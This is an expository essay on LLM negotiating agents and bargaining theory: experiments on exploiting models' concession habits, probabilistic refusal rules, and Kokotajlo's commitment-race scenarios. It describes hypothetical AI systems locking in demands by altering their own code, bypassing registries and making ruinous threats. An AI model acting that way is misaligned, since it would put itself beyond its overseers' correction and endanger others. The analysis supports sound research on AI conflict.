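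A buyer that can choose which of these three models bargains for it gets 91.4 per cent of the surplus from a Qwen3-Max seller, 41 points more than an equal split. This comes closer to measuring the seller's loss. The buyer needs to know only which model it faces, and one designed to exploit Qwen3-Max might get even more.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini-3-Pro as the strongest of the three against other companies' models, with an average of 66.7 per cent as a buyer. It usually opened by claiming 82 to 92 per cent of the surplus, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro made generous offers in the chip game. But Gemini-3-Pro's average includes negotiations with Qwen3-Max, the softest seller, which Qwen3-Max itself never faced because this comparison only pairs models from different companies. When buyers faced the same seller, Qwen3-Max was the hardest buyer, by about 5 points when GPT-5.2 was selling and 7 when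 Gemini-3-Pro was.

In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues treat users' choice of a negotiating model as a game, which they call a meta-game. The models bargain over how to divide a set of items that each side values differently. The researchers estimate how the models perform against one another, then look for equilibria in the users' choices.

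The same method applies to Liang and Xu's flagship models. Qwen3-Max gets the largest share as a buyer whichever model sells. A supplier who expects to face it does best with GPT-5.2, which keeps 40.9 per cent, although Gemini-3-Pro keeps 38.8 per cent and the difference could be due to chance. A supplier using Qwen3-Max would keep only 8.6 per cent, so it has a strong reason to switch.

Passing this test doesn't make an agent hard to exploit. In chicken, Bully and a program that always swerves form an equilibrium of the meta-game, even though Bully gets a much higher payoff.

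### Weaker models against stronger ones

Some older models made concessions that a careful bargainer would not make. In Liang and Xu's game, each side can secure a payoff of zero by refusing every contract, and the prompts included an instruction to refuse any contract that would lose money. Yet 36 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations with itself, and 20 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's, ended in a contract that one side should have refused. GPT-4o-mini usually made this mistake as a buyer, by agreeing to pay more than it could expect to earn from resale.

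The three flagship models never accepted a losing contract when negotiating against copies of themselves. Gemini-2.5-Flash, an older model that reasons before it answers, did so in about 3 per cent of negotiations. A simple program that calculates expected profit and blocks losing contracts would prevent such mistakes, but it would not stop a model from accepting a very small share of the surplus.

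Between two models from the same company, the stronger one also got better terms. GPT-5-mini kept 58 per cent of the surplus when it sold to a copy of itself, but only 48 per cent when it sold to GPT-5.2. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, it kept 65 per cent, partly because it held out longer. GPT-5.2's average profit as a seller was $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found a similar pattern across more than 30 models and 5,000 games, in which models divided items, negotiated treaties and decided together how to spend a budget. More capable models reached more efficient agreements but also took more from weaker opponents, and the change from fair to exploitative play occurred among the current leading models. The gap between models mattered less in the treaty game. Giving a model more computation for reasoning did not reliably improve its results.

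These findings conflict with Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models don't negotiate better. They compared four small models from one company, so differences in ability had little room to show. Liang and Xu's results also suggest a limit to the general pattern, since Qwen3-Max, a flagship, sold on worse terms than the other two.

The person who writes the prompt can also change a model's concessions. Liang and Xu compared telling an agent its user's true discount factor with telling it a different one, which the counterpart also saw. When a buyer's true discount factor was 0.9, buyers using five of the nine models earned more on average if the prompt gave a lower one, which made them seem less patient. In Rubinstein's bargaining model this should never help, because a more patient player gets a larger share. Buyers using GPT-5-mini gained 234 in profit when the prompt gave 0.7.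 Sellers with the same true discount factor did best on average when the prompt gave the true figure, whichever model they used.

Users could therefore gain by misreporting to their own language model, as they can with Kolumbus and Nisan's learning agents. The size of the gain is less certain, because Liang and Xu picked the best setting after seeing the results. They also changed only one side's prompt at a time, so the other user could not respond.

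### Cooperation until the last round

Negotiators who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a counterpart that exploits them. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) studied repeated play by having 25 models from seven developers play 38 games against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Most of the results described here concern games like the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0.

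Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models behaved differently in the last of ten rounds, when nobody could punish a defection.

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 99–100% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 87% | 0% |
| **GPT-5 Nano** | under 3% | under 3% |

A counterpart can exploit Gemini 3 Pro by defecting in round 9. This risks nothing, because Gemini 3 Pro always defects in round 10 anyway, and the counterpart gets 5 instead of 3 if Gemini 3 Pro is still cooperating in round 9. Gemini 3 Pro would need to defect earlier to prevent this, and a counterpart that foresaw the change would then defect earlier still.

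Claude Opus 4.6 loses money in a different way, by cooperating in the last round. If it cooperates 57 per cent of the time, an opponent can expect about 3.3 from defecting in that round and 1.7 from cooperating. The opponent can gain from this habit without knowing about it, because defecting pays more in the last round whatever Claude does.

A model's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't show how readily it would swerve in chicken. A model that only calculates its own payoff could defect every time in the prisoner's dilemma and still give way to a bully in chicken, while one that values fairness might do the opposite in both games.

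When models bargained with each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total and had no clear relation to how often they cooperated. Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41 per cent when both players named their shares at the same time. If a model always made the same demand, a counterpart could take the remaining 59 to 68 per cent. But the averages don't show how much the demands varied, and a counterpart gets nothing if the two demands add up to more than the total.

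What a counterpart learns about one model may also not apply to its replacement. Cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 Nano's smaller size may explain part of OpenAI's decline, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 per cent of the time.

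### A counterpart that learns the habit

Evidence that particular tactics work against language models predates most of these studies. Bianchi and colleagues (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, found that behavioural cues could raise an agent's payoff by up to 20 per cent. But a tactic that works on average is different from one that a counterpart has learned by bargaining repeatedly with the same model.

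The experiments with general-purpose models did not measure this kind of learning. Qian and colleagues kept each type of player in its own group, and the house and car negotiations paired copies of the same model. Liang and Xu mixed different models, but their prompts described the game without giving any record of the opponent's earlier deals. Affonso's players could see the history of their match, which lasted at most 20 rounds, but cooperation rates don't measure how much a player gained by learning its opponent's habits. For most of these models, exploitability is therefore inferred from their habits.

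The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a buyer against a single fixed Qwen3 seller. If failed negotiations count as zero, the seller's average share of the available surplus fell from roughly 55 per cent to about 15 as the buyer learned. The buyer's gains probably came partly from general bargaining skill, but its weaker results against unfamiliar sellers suggest that they also depended on what it had learned about this one. Qwen3 models were also soft sellers in the car negotiations and in Liang and Xu's game, so this seller may have been unusually easy to exploit.

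A counterpart may not need to deal with the same company repeatedly to learn this way. If it knows which model the company uses and can access that model, it can rehearse thousands of negotiations in private. It would still have to guess the company's prompt, and in the house sale, leaving out a description of the property changed GPT-4.1-mini's price by thousands of dollars.

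## Concession rules that do not reward hard bargaining

If a counterpart can practice in private against the same model, a company can't rely on keeping its agent's concession policy secret. It can instead choose a policy that gives the counterpart no reason to press, even if the counterpart knows the policy exactly. Under such a policy, the counterpart's expected payoff from pressing is no higher than its payoff from the reference outcome, such as an equal split or mutual swerving.

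Suppose the counterpart gets F from the reference outcome, W if it presses and the agent gives way, and L if it presses and the agent refuses. If the agent gives way with probability p, the condition is

pW + (1 − p)L ≤ F, or p ≤ (F − L)/(W − L).

An agent that always gives way violates this condition whenever W is larger than F, while one that never gives way usually meets it but gets nothing from a counterpart that presses anyway. The formula gives the highest probability of conceding that doesn't make pressure profitable.

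### Twelve units and a demand for seven

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and artificial intelligence, described a rule for responders in a science-fiction novel. The online essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes and applies this rule. In the novel, the players divide 12 units, and the responder considers 6 each fair. If the proposer demands 7, then F is 6, W is 7 and L is 0, so the responder can accept with a probability of up to 6/7. The table shows the limit for larger demands and what happens when the responder accepts at that limit.

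| Proposer's demand | Highest safe acceptance probability | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7** | 0.857 | 6 | 4.29 | 1.71 |
| **8** | 0.750 | 6 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **9** | 0.667 | 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| **11** | 0.545 | 6 | 0.55 | 5.45 |

A responder who refused every demand above 6 would get nothing in any of these cases.

At exactly these probabilities, the proposer expects 6 whatever it demands, so it has no reason to prefer the fair split. Yudkowsky therefore sets each probability slightly below the limit and widens the gap as the demand grows. If the responder accepts a demand for 7 with probability 0.84 and a demand for 8 with probability 0.72, the proposer expects 5.88 from the first and 5.76 from the second.

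Schelling worked out the same limit for threats much earlier. In "Randomization of Promises and Threats", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), a player gets 0 by complying with a threat. A player who defies it gains 1 if the threat is not carried out and loses X if it is. The threat deters this player if the probability of carrying it out is above 1/(1 + X). A proposer who demands 7 instead of 6 gains 1 if the responder accepts and loses 6 if the responder refuses, so the responder has to refuse with a probability above 1/7 to deter the higher demand.

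Schelling also noted that a smaller punishment can replace a smaller probability. A responder who is buying goods could accept the proposer's terms for only six sevenths of the quantity. If both sides' gains are proportional to quantity, each gets the same as under the rule, without dice. But this fails if the proposer can sell the rest to someone else on the same terms.

The limit also falls if the proposer can try again. If it can ask for 6 after a refusal and be sure of getting it, L is 6, and any chance that the responder will accept 7 makes the higher demand worth trying. If the delay reduces the value of the later deal by a tenth, L is 5.4 and the responder can accept 7 with a probability of up to 0.375. A responder can restore the original limit by ending the talks after one refusal, but it then loses deals with proposers who would have returned with a better offer for honest reasons.

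People already refuse low offers often enough that these earn proposers less than an equal split. *Ultimatum Game*, an online reference article, describes a $10 experiment in which responders accepted $5 in 96 per cent of cases, $4 in 79 per cent, $3 in 45 per cent and $1 in 20 per cent. A proposer could therefore expect $4.80 from an equal split, $4.74 from keeping $6 and $3.15 from keeping $7. Yudkowsky's rule would allow responders to accept $3 up to 71 per cent of the time.

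The same article suggests why people might refuse more than the rule requires. Some responders accept almost anything, and a proposer often can't tell who they are. Suppose most responders accept $3 with probability 0.7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept it with probability 0.9, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 belongs to the second group, offering $3 pays better than offering $5. The others would have to refuse $3 more often to prevent this. A single responder has little reason to do so, since its own refusals barely change the average that an anonymous proposer faces. An agent that can prove which rule it follows avoids this problem.

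### Swerving four times in five

In chicken, the rule applies when the agent sees that the other driver intends to go straight. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, mutual swerving gives F = 3, while W = 3.5 and L = 1, so the limit is 2/2.5, or 0.8. If the agent swerves with a probability just below 0.8, the other driver expects just under 3 from going straight and does better by swerving.

Against a driver who goes straight anyway, the agent expects about 1.4 points, compared with 1.5 if it always swerved. Against a driver it can deter, it gets a point and a half more than it would by always swerving.

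A worse crash allows the agent to swerve more often. If a crash is worth −8 to each driver, the limit rises to about 0.957, so an agent facing a driver who never swerves would crash about once in 23 encounters. Its expected payoff against that driver is about 1.09, or 0.41 less than it would get by always swerving. As long as a crash is equally bad for both drivers, this loss stays below half a point.

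These calculations treat a crash as an ordinary loss. No carmaker could program a car to drive at pedestrians once in every 23 encounters, or even once in a million. Where refusing to yield would injure someone, an agent needs a milder penalty, such as delay, or a penalty that someone else imposes.

### Observation and trusted dice

The agent must respond differently to pressure and to restraint. If it swerves 80 per cent of the time whatever the other driver does, the other driver expects a payoff of 3 from going straight and only 2.7 from swerving. The rule works because the agent always swerves when the other driver does. The other driver also has to trust that the agent will swerve, since it could gain half a point by going straight at that moment.

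An agent that can't see the other's move in time needs a reliable prediction. Suppose it judges the other driver's intention correctly with probability a, and always swerves when it expects no pressure. When it does expect pressure, it can swerve with a probability of at most

(4a − 2)/(4a − 1.5).

At 90 per cent accuracy the limit is 0.76, and at 75 per cent it is 0.67. If the agent is right only half the time, it must never swerve when it expects pressure. Poor prediction misses some pressure and also penalises drivers who meant to swerve.

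The counterpart must also believe that the agent is randomizing. In a single encounter, an agent that accepts a demand for 7 six times in seven will usually look the same as one that always accepts. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its author, the head of risk analysis at a financial technology company, met this problem in a pay review. He told his boss that he would certainly stay if he received the top rating, and that the probability would be 0.9 if he received an average rating, 0.7 if he received a below-average one, and 0.5 if the company put him on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed.

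The employee's boss did not see the roll. The employee had offered to fix the random number in advance and give his boss a hash of it, a digital fingerprint that would later show whether he had changed the number, but his boss thought this unnecessary. Where the parties trust each other less, both could contribute to the random number so that neither could choose the result. The counterpart must not learn the result before it makes its demand, or it will press only when it knows the agent will give way.

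The pay review shows that someone can use such a rule at work, but it doesn't show that the rule raised his rating. One reader warned that in a workplace less used to thinking about risk, colleagues might see the schedule as a trick and trust him less.

### Compared with other policies

The next table compares three responses to a driver who goes straight. In each case the agent swerves if the other driver swerves. If the share of drivers who never swerve is above the figure in the last column, the agent would do better by always yielding.

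| Crash payoff | Response to pressure | Against a driver who knows the policy | Against one who never swerves | Largest share who never swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Always yield | 1.5 | 1.5 | n/a |
| **1** | Yield just under 80% of the time | 3 | 1.4 | 94% |
| **1** | Never yield | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| **−8** | Always yield | 1.5 | 1.5 | n/a |
| **−8** | Yield just under 96% of the time | 3 | 1.09 | 78% |
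| **−8** | Never yield | 3 | −8 | 14% |

Never yielding deters informed drivers just as well, but it does much more harm when deterrence fails. This is why Schelling argued for making a threat no larger than necessary. If the threatener has misjudged what the other side wants, the message didn't arrive, or the other side had already committed itself, the threat can fail, and the threatener then has to carry it out.

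Keeping the policy secret would defeat its purpose. A driver who assumes that the agent will swerve 90 per cent of the time expects 3.25 from going straight, and so goes straight. Schelling pointed out that players randomise in games of pure conflict so that opponents can't anticipate them, but often want to be anticipated correctly in games with some common interest. Secrecy is more useful to an agent that would give in under pressure, because it can pretend to be one of Abreu and Gul's obstinate types.

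If the two sides will meet again, the agent loses less by swerving now to avoid a crash and retaliating in the next round, as Godfather and the punishing car on the one-lane bridge did. Its counterpart gains half a point now but loses at least a point and a half if the agent goes straight next time. If the counterpart values both rounds equally, retaliating slightly more than a third of the time is enough to outweigh the gain. A buyer and seller who will never meet again can't use this method, but the probabilistic rule still works for them.

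### Different ideas of what is fair

The rule needs a reference outcome, and the two sides may honestly disagree about it. If each refused anything less than its own idea of a fair share, even a small disagreement would leave both with nothing. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed accepting a bargain that seems unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain that seems fair. Randomization came later, as a way of producing such bargains.

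*Cooperative Oracles*, a later essay, gives a formal version with an example from the prisoner's dilemma. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate fully and 0 if neither does. Each thinks it should get 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each also insists that for every unit it falls short of 1.1, the other must get 0.1 less than 0.8. At the best outcome that satisfies both, each gets x, where

x = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − x),

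so x is about 0.77. Their incompatible claims cost each of them less than a quarter of what full cooperation would have brought.

In a reply to Yudkowsky's 2013 essay, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the extra penalty. Each side would then get exactly what the other considers its fair share, which is 0.8 in this example. Another reader objected that a party whose own payoff is the same either way has no reason to leave the other a high share instead of a low one. A small penalty gives it a reason, and here lowers each side's payoff by about 0.03.

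Larger disagreements cause large losses under either method. With 12 units, a proposer who sincerely believes it deserves 9 loses a third of its deals with a responder who thinks 6 is fair. Neither method determines who is right. Yudkowsky's essay assumes that each side has some way of identifying a fair outcome, because there is no natural exchange rate between the units of the two parties' payoffs.

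### Counterparts that cannot respond

The incentive condition has to apply to whoever chose the delegate, because a penalty won't influence a delegate that can't change its behaviour. Suppose a company sends a program that demands 7 of the 12 units and has no authority to accept less. Refusing won't change the program's demand, but if responders always gave in to such programs, every company would have a reason to send one.

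*Ultimatum Game* makes the same argument about a robot that refuses any offer below $9 out of $10. If someone designed the robot to behave this way, a proposer who considers $5 fair should offer it $9 at most 55 per cent of the time. This does not apply to a field that yields an unfair amount of grain, since nobody designed it to do so, and nobody should turn down the harvest for that reason.

A useful test is whether the other side would still make the demand if agents like this one always refused it. A shop with thousands of other customers may keep its fixed price whatever one buyer does, so a buyer who refuses only loses the purchase. Participants in experiments seem to draw a similar distinction. *Ultimatum Game* cites work by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher in which responders accepted $2 much more often when the rules prevented the proposer from offering more.

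The test is hard to apply when a company has reason to disguise its choice as a technical limit. An agent that can't tell whether it faces a choice or a real limit may do best to keep to the rule if it loses little by refusing, as in the chicken game with the mild crash. It should yield if it would lose a lot by refusing and it's unlikely that anyone chose the demand for its effect.

### Is refusing a threat?

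A responder who announces that it will sometimes refuse 5 units is saying that it will hurt both sides unless the proposer offers more. This looks like a threat, which is a problem for Yudkowsky, whose 2013 essay rules out giving in to blackmail. If proposers should ignore threats, perhaps they should ignore this one too.

The rule is a threat in the broad sense used by Slantchev (2014) in the course notes *National Security Strategy*. Slantchev treats threats and promises as conditional moves that can deter or compel an action, and the rule is meant to deter. A narrower definition covers only punishments that the punisher would prefer not to carry out. Under that definition, a landlord who warns of eviction is not making a threat if he would rather have an empty flat than a tenant who doesn't pay. The responder is still making a threat, because it loses 5 units by refusing.

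The rule's formula doesn't depend on whether the reference outcome is fair. Defenders can distinguish the rule from blackmail by saying that it only removes the gain from demanding more than a fair share, while a blackmailer tries to push the victim below one. But a responder that claims 8 of the 12 units for itself can use the same formula. It can accept an offer of 6 with a probability just under 2/3, so that the proposer expects slightly less than 4 from offering 6, and 4 from offering 8. A proposer that considers 6 fair can defend itself by offering 8 just under three quarters of the time and otherwise walking away, so that the responder expects slightly less than 6.

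So the dispute is about which division to treat as the default, which the payoffs alone don't determine. A proposer that wants as many units as possible and knows that the responder will follow the rule should ask for 6, whether or not we use the label "threat".

### Refusing after the demand

Once the proposer has demanded 7, a responder who refuses loses 5 and can't undo the demand. Subgame perfection, which Rubinstein's analysis of bargaining also requires, therefore excludes the rule.

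*Ultimatum Game* frames the question as a dispute between theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best consequences from now on, which means accepting any positive offer. Evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, also recommends accepting, because the responder already knows the offer. Yudkowsky favours logical decision theory, under which a responder should also count the effect of its decision procedure on a proposer who predicted it. A responder whose procedure leads to refusals gets better offers from such a proposer.

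This argument works only if the proposer can predict the responder well. It is also incomplete because, according to *Ultimatum Game*, nobody has derived the probabilistic rule from a formal version of logical decision theory. When both sides reason this way, each may try to fix its own policy first, which leads back to a race to commit.

A designer can avoid the dispute by making later reconsideration impossible. Slantchev lists reducing one's freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk as ways to make a commitment credible. Software can reduce freedom of action by using a fixed formula to set the acceptance probability and code to draw the random number, as Nguyen and colleagues' freight broker uses a formula to set its prices. A language model with the rule only in its prompt could still abandon the rule during its reasoning and accept.

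### What a learner has to experience

A counterpart that doesn't know the rule has to learn from experience that pressing for more doesn't help, which takes many rounds if the penalty is small. If a responder accepts a demand for 7 with probability 0.84, the proposer averages 5.88 instead of 6, but each result is either 0 or 7. The proposer would need about 1,800 trials before the shortfall reached two standard errors, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. At an acceptance probability of 0.7 it would need about 34, and at 0.5 about eight. A responder whose counterparts are still learning the rule should therefore refuse more often than the formula requires, at least at first.

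People are slow to learn even from larger differences. Brenner and Vriend (2003), in *On the Behavior of Proposers in Ultimatum Games*, had 59 participants make 100 offers each to computer responders that accepted with fixed probabilities. The participants had 9 units to divide and would have earned the most on average by offering 1. Each further unit lowered their expected payoff by at least 10 per cent. Their average offer began near 4 and fell so slowly that, at the same rate, it would have taken hundreds more rounds to reach 1.

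Publishing the probabilities helps, but less than one might expect. Qi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Stochasticity of Ultimatum Games*, repeated the experiment with 634 students in China, who each made 200 offers, with 200 points to split each time. An offer of 50 had the highest expected payoff. The average offer was 90.8 among students who had to learn the probabilities and 74.4 among those who saw them on the screen. The more risk-averse students offered more. This should make Yudkowsky's rule more effective against cautious people, who would rather have a certain 6 than a gamble worth almost 6. Against a counterpart that enjoys gambling, the responder would need to refuse more often.

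The computers in both experiments followed fixed rules, but human responders learn. Cooper and Dutcher combined data from seven papers on repeated ultimatum games and found that responders accept high offers more often and low offers less often as they gain experience. In *Learning (Not) To Yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2010) found that whether play becomes fair or unequal depends on which side yields first. An agent that plans to become firmer later may therefore teach its counterpart to press before then.

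A run of luck may mislead a learning algorithm. Suppose a Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 plays chicken against an agent that yields to pressure 75 per cent of the time. Going straight is worth 2.875 on average, less than the 3 from mutual swerving. But if the learner's estimate starts at 2.875, three concessions in a row raise it to 3.04, and going straight looks better again. Smaller steps would make such mistakes rarer, but the learner would also take longer to learn that going straight is worth less.

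Deng and colleagues' mean-based learners can't learn that such a rule doesn't reward hard bargaining, because they judge each action by what it would have earned against the other side's actual moves. When such a learner swerves, the agent swerves too, and the learner calculates that going straight would have earned 3.5 instead of 3. When the learner goes straight, the agent still swerves almost 80 per cent of the time, so going straight still looks better than swerving. The learner ends up going straight in every round, and the agent averages 1.4. Swerving would look better to this learner only if the agent went straight in more than half of all rounds.

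## When both sides commit to refuse

Yudkowsky's rule protects an agent from a counterpart that can still lower its demand. If both sides have already bound themselves, neither can back down. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 research agenda: two AI systems contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of it. Verifying what the other side has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either learns of the other's. The successors then can't give way, as flexible players eventually do in a war of attrition.

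### Why agents might race to commit

Schelling saw that both sides could end up committed to refuse if they sent binding letters that crossed in the post. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems might be prone to the same danger.

His argument concerns what he calls consequentialists, agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions. They ignore history, including whether someone arranged their options to put pressure on them. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if refusing would be worse for it, unless it expects a reputation for giving in to be worse still. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first gets most of what it wants, because complying is then the other's best option.

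What each agent knows when it commits matters more than the clock time. An agent that learns of the other's commitment before making its own will comply with it. Learning about a counterpart, or even thinking hard about what it will do, can therefore weaken an agent's position. Each agent gains by committing early, while it still knows little about the world, its counterpart and bargaining.

Suppose two drivers in a game of chicken each decide whether to commit to going straight without knowing whether the other has committed. If neither commits, both swerve. With Littman and Stone's payoffs, but with a crash worth −8, a driver does better to commit if the chance that the other has committed is below 5 per cent. If both drivers estimate that chance at 2 per cent, both will commit and they will crash. Racing to commit is therefore most dangerous when agents underestimate how many others are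 doing the same.

Commitments made in self-defence can also conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

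Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, of which A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 33.3 and B 66.7, which is two thirds of each side's maximum. If A insists on the Nash share and B on the Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their claims add up to about 117, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two sides meet many years after committing and end up in all-out war.

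Kokotajlo calls these claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" and does not say that disaster is likely. One objection is that capable agents would see the danger and wait. He answers that waiting benefits them as a group, but each gains by committing before the others. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people today, but he doubts that this is reassuring about AI systems, which might bind themselves by altering their own code, prove more easily that they had done so, and have less to fear from retaliation.

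### Could capable agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky thinks a race to commit first can occur only between agents that reward commitments. He would apply his probabilistic rule to an excessive demand no matter how early the other side committed to it, so the other side would gain nothing by committing first. Kokotajlo largely agrees, but an agent that follows this rule isn't a consequentialist in his sense, because it sometimes refuses an offer that would leave it better off. He is less confident that people will build AI systems this way, since under standard accounts of rationality an agent should choose the best response to what the other side does.

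A commitment to refuse also has to be known in advance to deter a threat. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man on an island whose companion enslaves him by threatening to blow them both up. The man frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. One day his companion forgets this and threatens him again over a coconut. The man refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

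Aggressive commitment can also backfire if enough counterparts resist it. Suppose every driver swerves when the other driver swerves, but some refuse to swerve for a driver who has committed to going straight. By the calculation behind Yudkowsky's rule, committing then has a lower expected payoff than swerving if more than 20 per cent of drivers refuse. That threshold falls to just over 4 per cent if a crash is worth −8. Kokotajlo similarly expects most AI systems to have learned some resistance to exploitation before they could enter such a race. He is optimistic overall but still considers the risk unacceptably high. However, resistance deters only agents that expect it, and an agent that committed early may not have expected it.

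*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 essay about artificial superintelligence, disputes that agents need to hurry. An agent that deliberately avoids looking at the other's commitment can take as long as it likes over its own. The essay adds a penalty for overlapping claims. If both sides claim 51 per cent of a pie, each cuts the other down to the 49 per cent that its own claim leaves, and then by a further half point for every point that it falls short of that claim. Both end up with x, where

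x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

so x is 47. Small misjudgements then cost little, but large ones are ruinous. If both claimed 60 per cent, each would first be cut to 40 and end up with 20, and if both claimed 70 per cent, nothing would be left.

The essay's argument may have a flaw, which its author noticed later. An agent might benefit from yielding to opponents that committed before they knew it would yield. This exception seems harmless, since it can't have encouraged them to commit. But if many agents make it, committing early becomes advantageous again, and the race to commit first may return.

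A more general remedy is updatelessness. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned the other side's move, even if another action looks better afterwards. Learning of a commitment then can't force it to comply, so Yudkowsky argues that it never has a reason to avoid learning anything.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, accepts this but sees a difficulty in choosing the policy. An agent whose action depends on what it learns can respond well to some counterparts, but others will exploit that dependence. The best policy depends on how common the agent initially believes each kind of counterpart to be.

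In a game of Chicken where a crash is worth −8, suppose an updateless driver believes that 3 per cent of drivers never swerve and that the rest will predict its policy and best respond. Always going straight is then worth about 3.16 on average, while Yudkowsky's rule is worth 2.94. If the driver instead believes that 10 per cent never swerve, going straight is worth 2.35 and the rule 2.81. Two updateless drivers who start from the 3 per cent estimate will therefore both go straight and crash, and neither will swerve even after learning what the other has done.

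As a compromise, one of Soto's readers suggested that the agent ignore observations its policy requires it to ignore, but always use the results of its own reasoning. The agent would then never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto replied that other agents might still exploit this, and might commit before their beliefs had time to converge.

The dispute is mainly about whether capable agents will settle on compatible policies. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to find a way of bargaining that gives neither side a reason to outmanoeuvre the other. Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which doesn't get easier as the player improves, because the opponent improves too. Nobody has tested either view on the kind of agents they have in mind.

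### Commitments that bind after a delay

If both sides may commit before they see each other's commitments, one remedy is to leave time to reconsider. In a simple version, one side demands 60 per cent but withdraws the demand if the other has made an incompatible commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems might reject this, because a counterpart that knew about the escape clause could exploit it by demanding more.

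Under a more elaborate proposal, only the party that committed later can make its withdrawal depend on what the other decides. This requires a trusted public registry, such as a blockchain or an international body, to record when each party commits. In the proposal's version of chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, while a driver who goes straight alone gains 10 and one who swerves alone loses 20.

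1. Alice registers a commitment to go straight. A second later Bob does the same, before he has seen hers. Neither commitment binds for one minute.
2. During that minute, each submits a sealed final decision. Alice decides to keep her commitment. Bob registered later, so he may make his decision depend on hers, and he decides to withdraw if she keeps hers.
3. After the minute is up, they open the decisions. Alice goes straight and Bob swerves.

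The seals keep Alice from starting a new race by showing early that she won't back down. To discourage leaks, the registry lets anyone who learns a decision early cancel that commitment.

Bob can also use the delay to propose a deal that is better for both. He might suggest that they both stop, and that he publicly call Alice the braver driver and give her 1 point. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Another rule lets Alice make her withdrawal conditional on Bob doing so.

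The registry doesn't remove the advantage of committing first, but it gives the slower party a chance to avoid the crash. Bob could still keep his commitment and gamble that Alice will withdraw hers. The rules work only if both parties make their commitments through the registry. An agent that could bind itself immediately by altering its own code would have a reason to bypass the registry, so the proposal depends on enough participants refusing to accept commitments made elsewhere.

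### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement changes how the parties settle a dispute so that each is at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would have used. The parties can adopt it without agreeing on who should win.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) explains why this can be easier than agreeing on an outcome. Two drivers could agree to toss a coin for who goes straight. But if each expects the other to swerve, both will think the coin toss makes them worse off. A driver may also falsely claim to expect the other to swerve, to get better terms.

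The example is a game of chicken in which player 2 has an extra option, conceding, that gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Without an agreement, player 2 would never concede, because swerving always gives player 2 more. But the players can make a binding agreement before the game. Each secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and the two words determine what they do and how much player 1 pays player 2.

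| Words written | Original payoffs | New payoffs | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **Only player 1 dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| **Only player 2 dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and receives 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and receives 4 |

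Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the strategic problem stays the same. In both versions, a player should dare only if the probability that the other will swerve is above 5/6. If the players choose as they would have in the original game, neither can end up worse off, because every payoff rises except the one for daring alone, which stays at 5.

The agreement has to keep some risk of a crash. If both players got 4 when both dared, daring would be the better choice whatever the other did. Both would then dare and get 4, so a player who had expected to win 5 in the original game would reject the agreement.

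Some games have no unused option like conceding, but Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between players can still make such improvements possible. The players can also sell an outside investor a contract whose value depends on the result, which makes an improvement possible in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments, made improvements larger and much more common.

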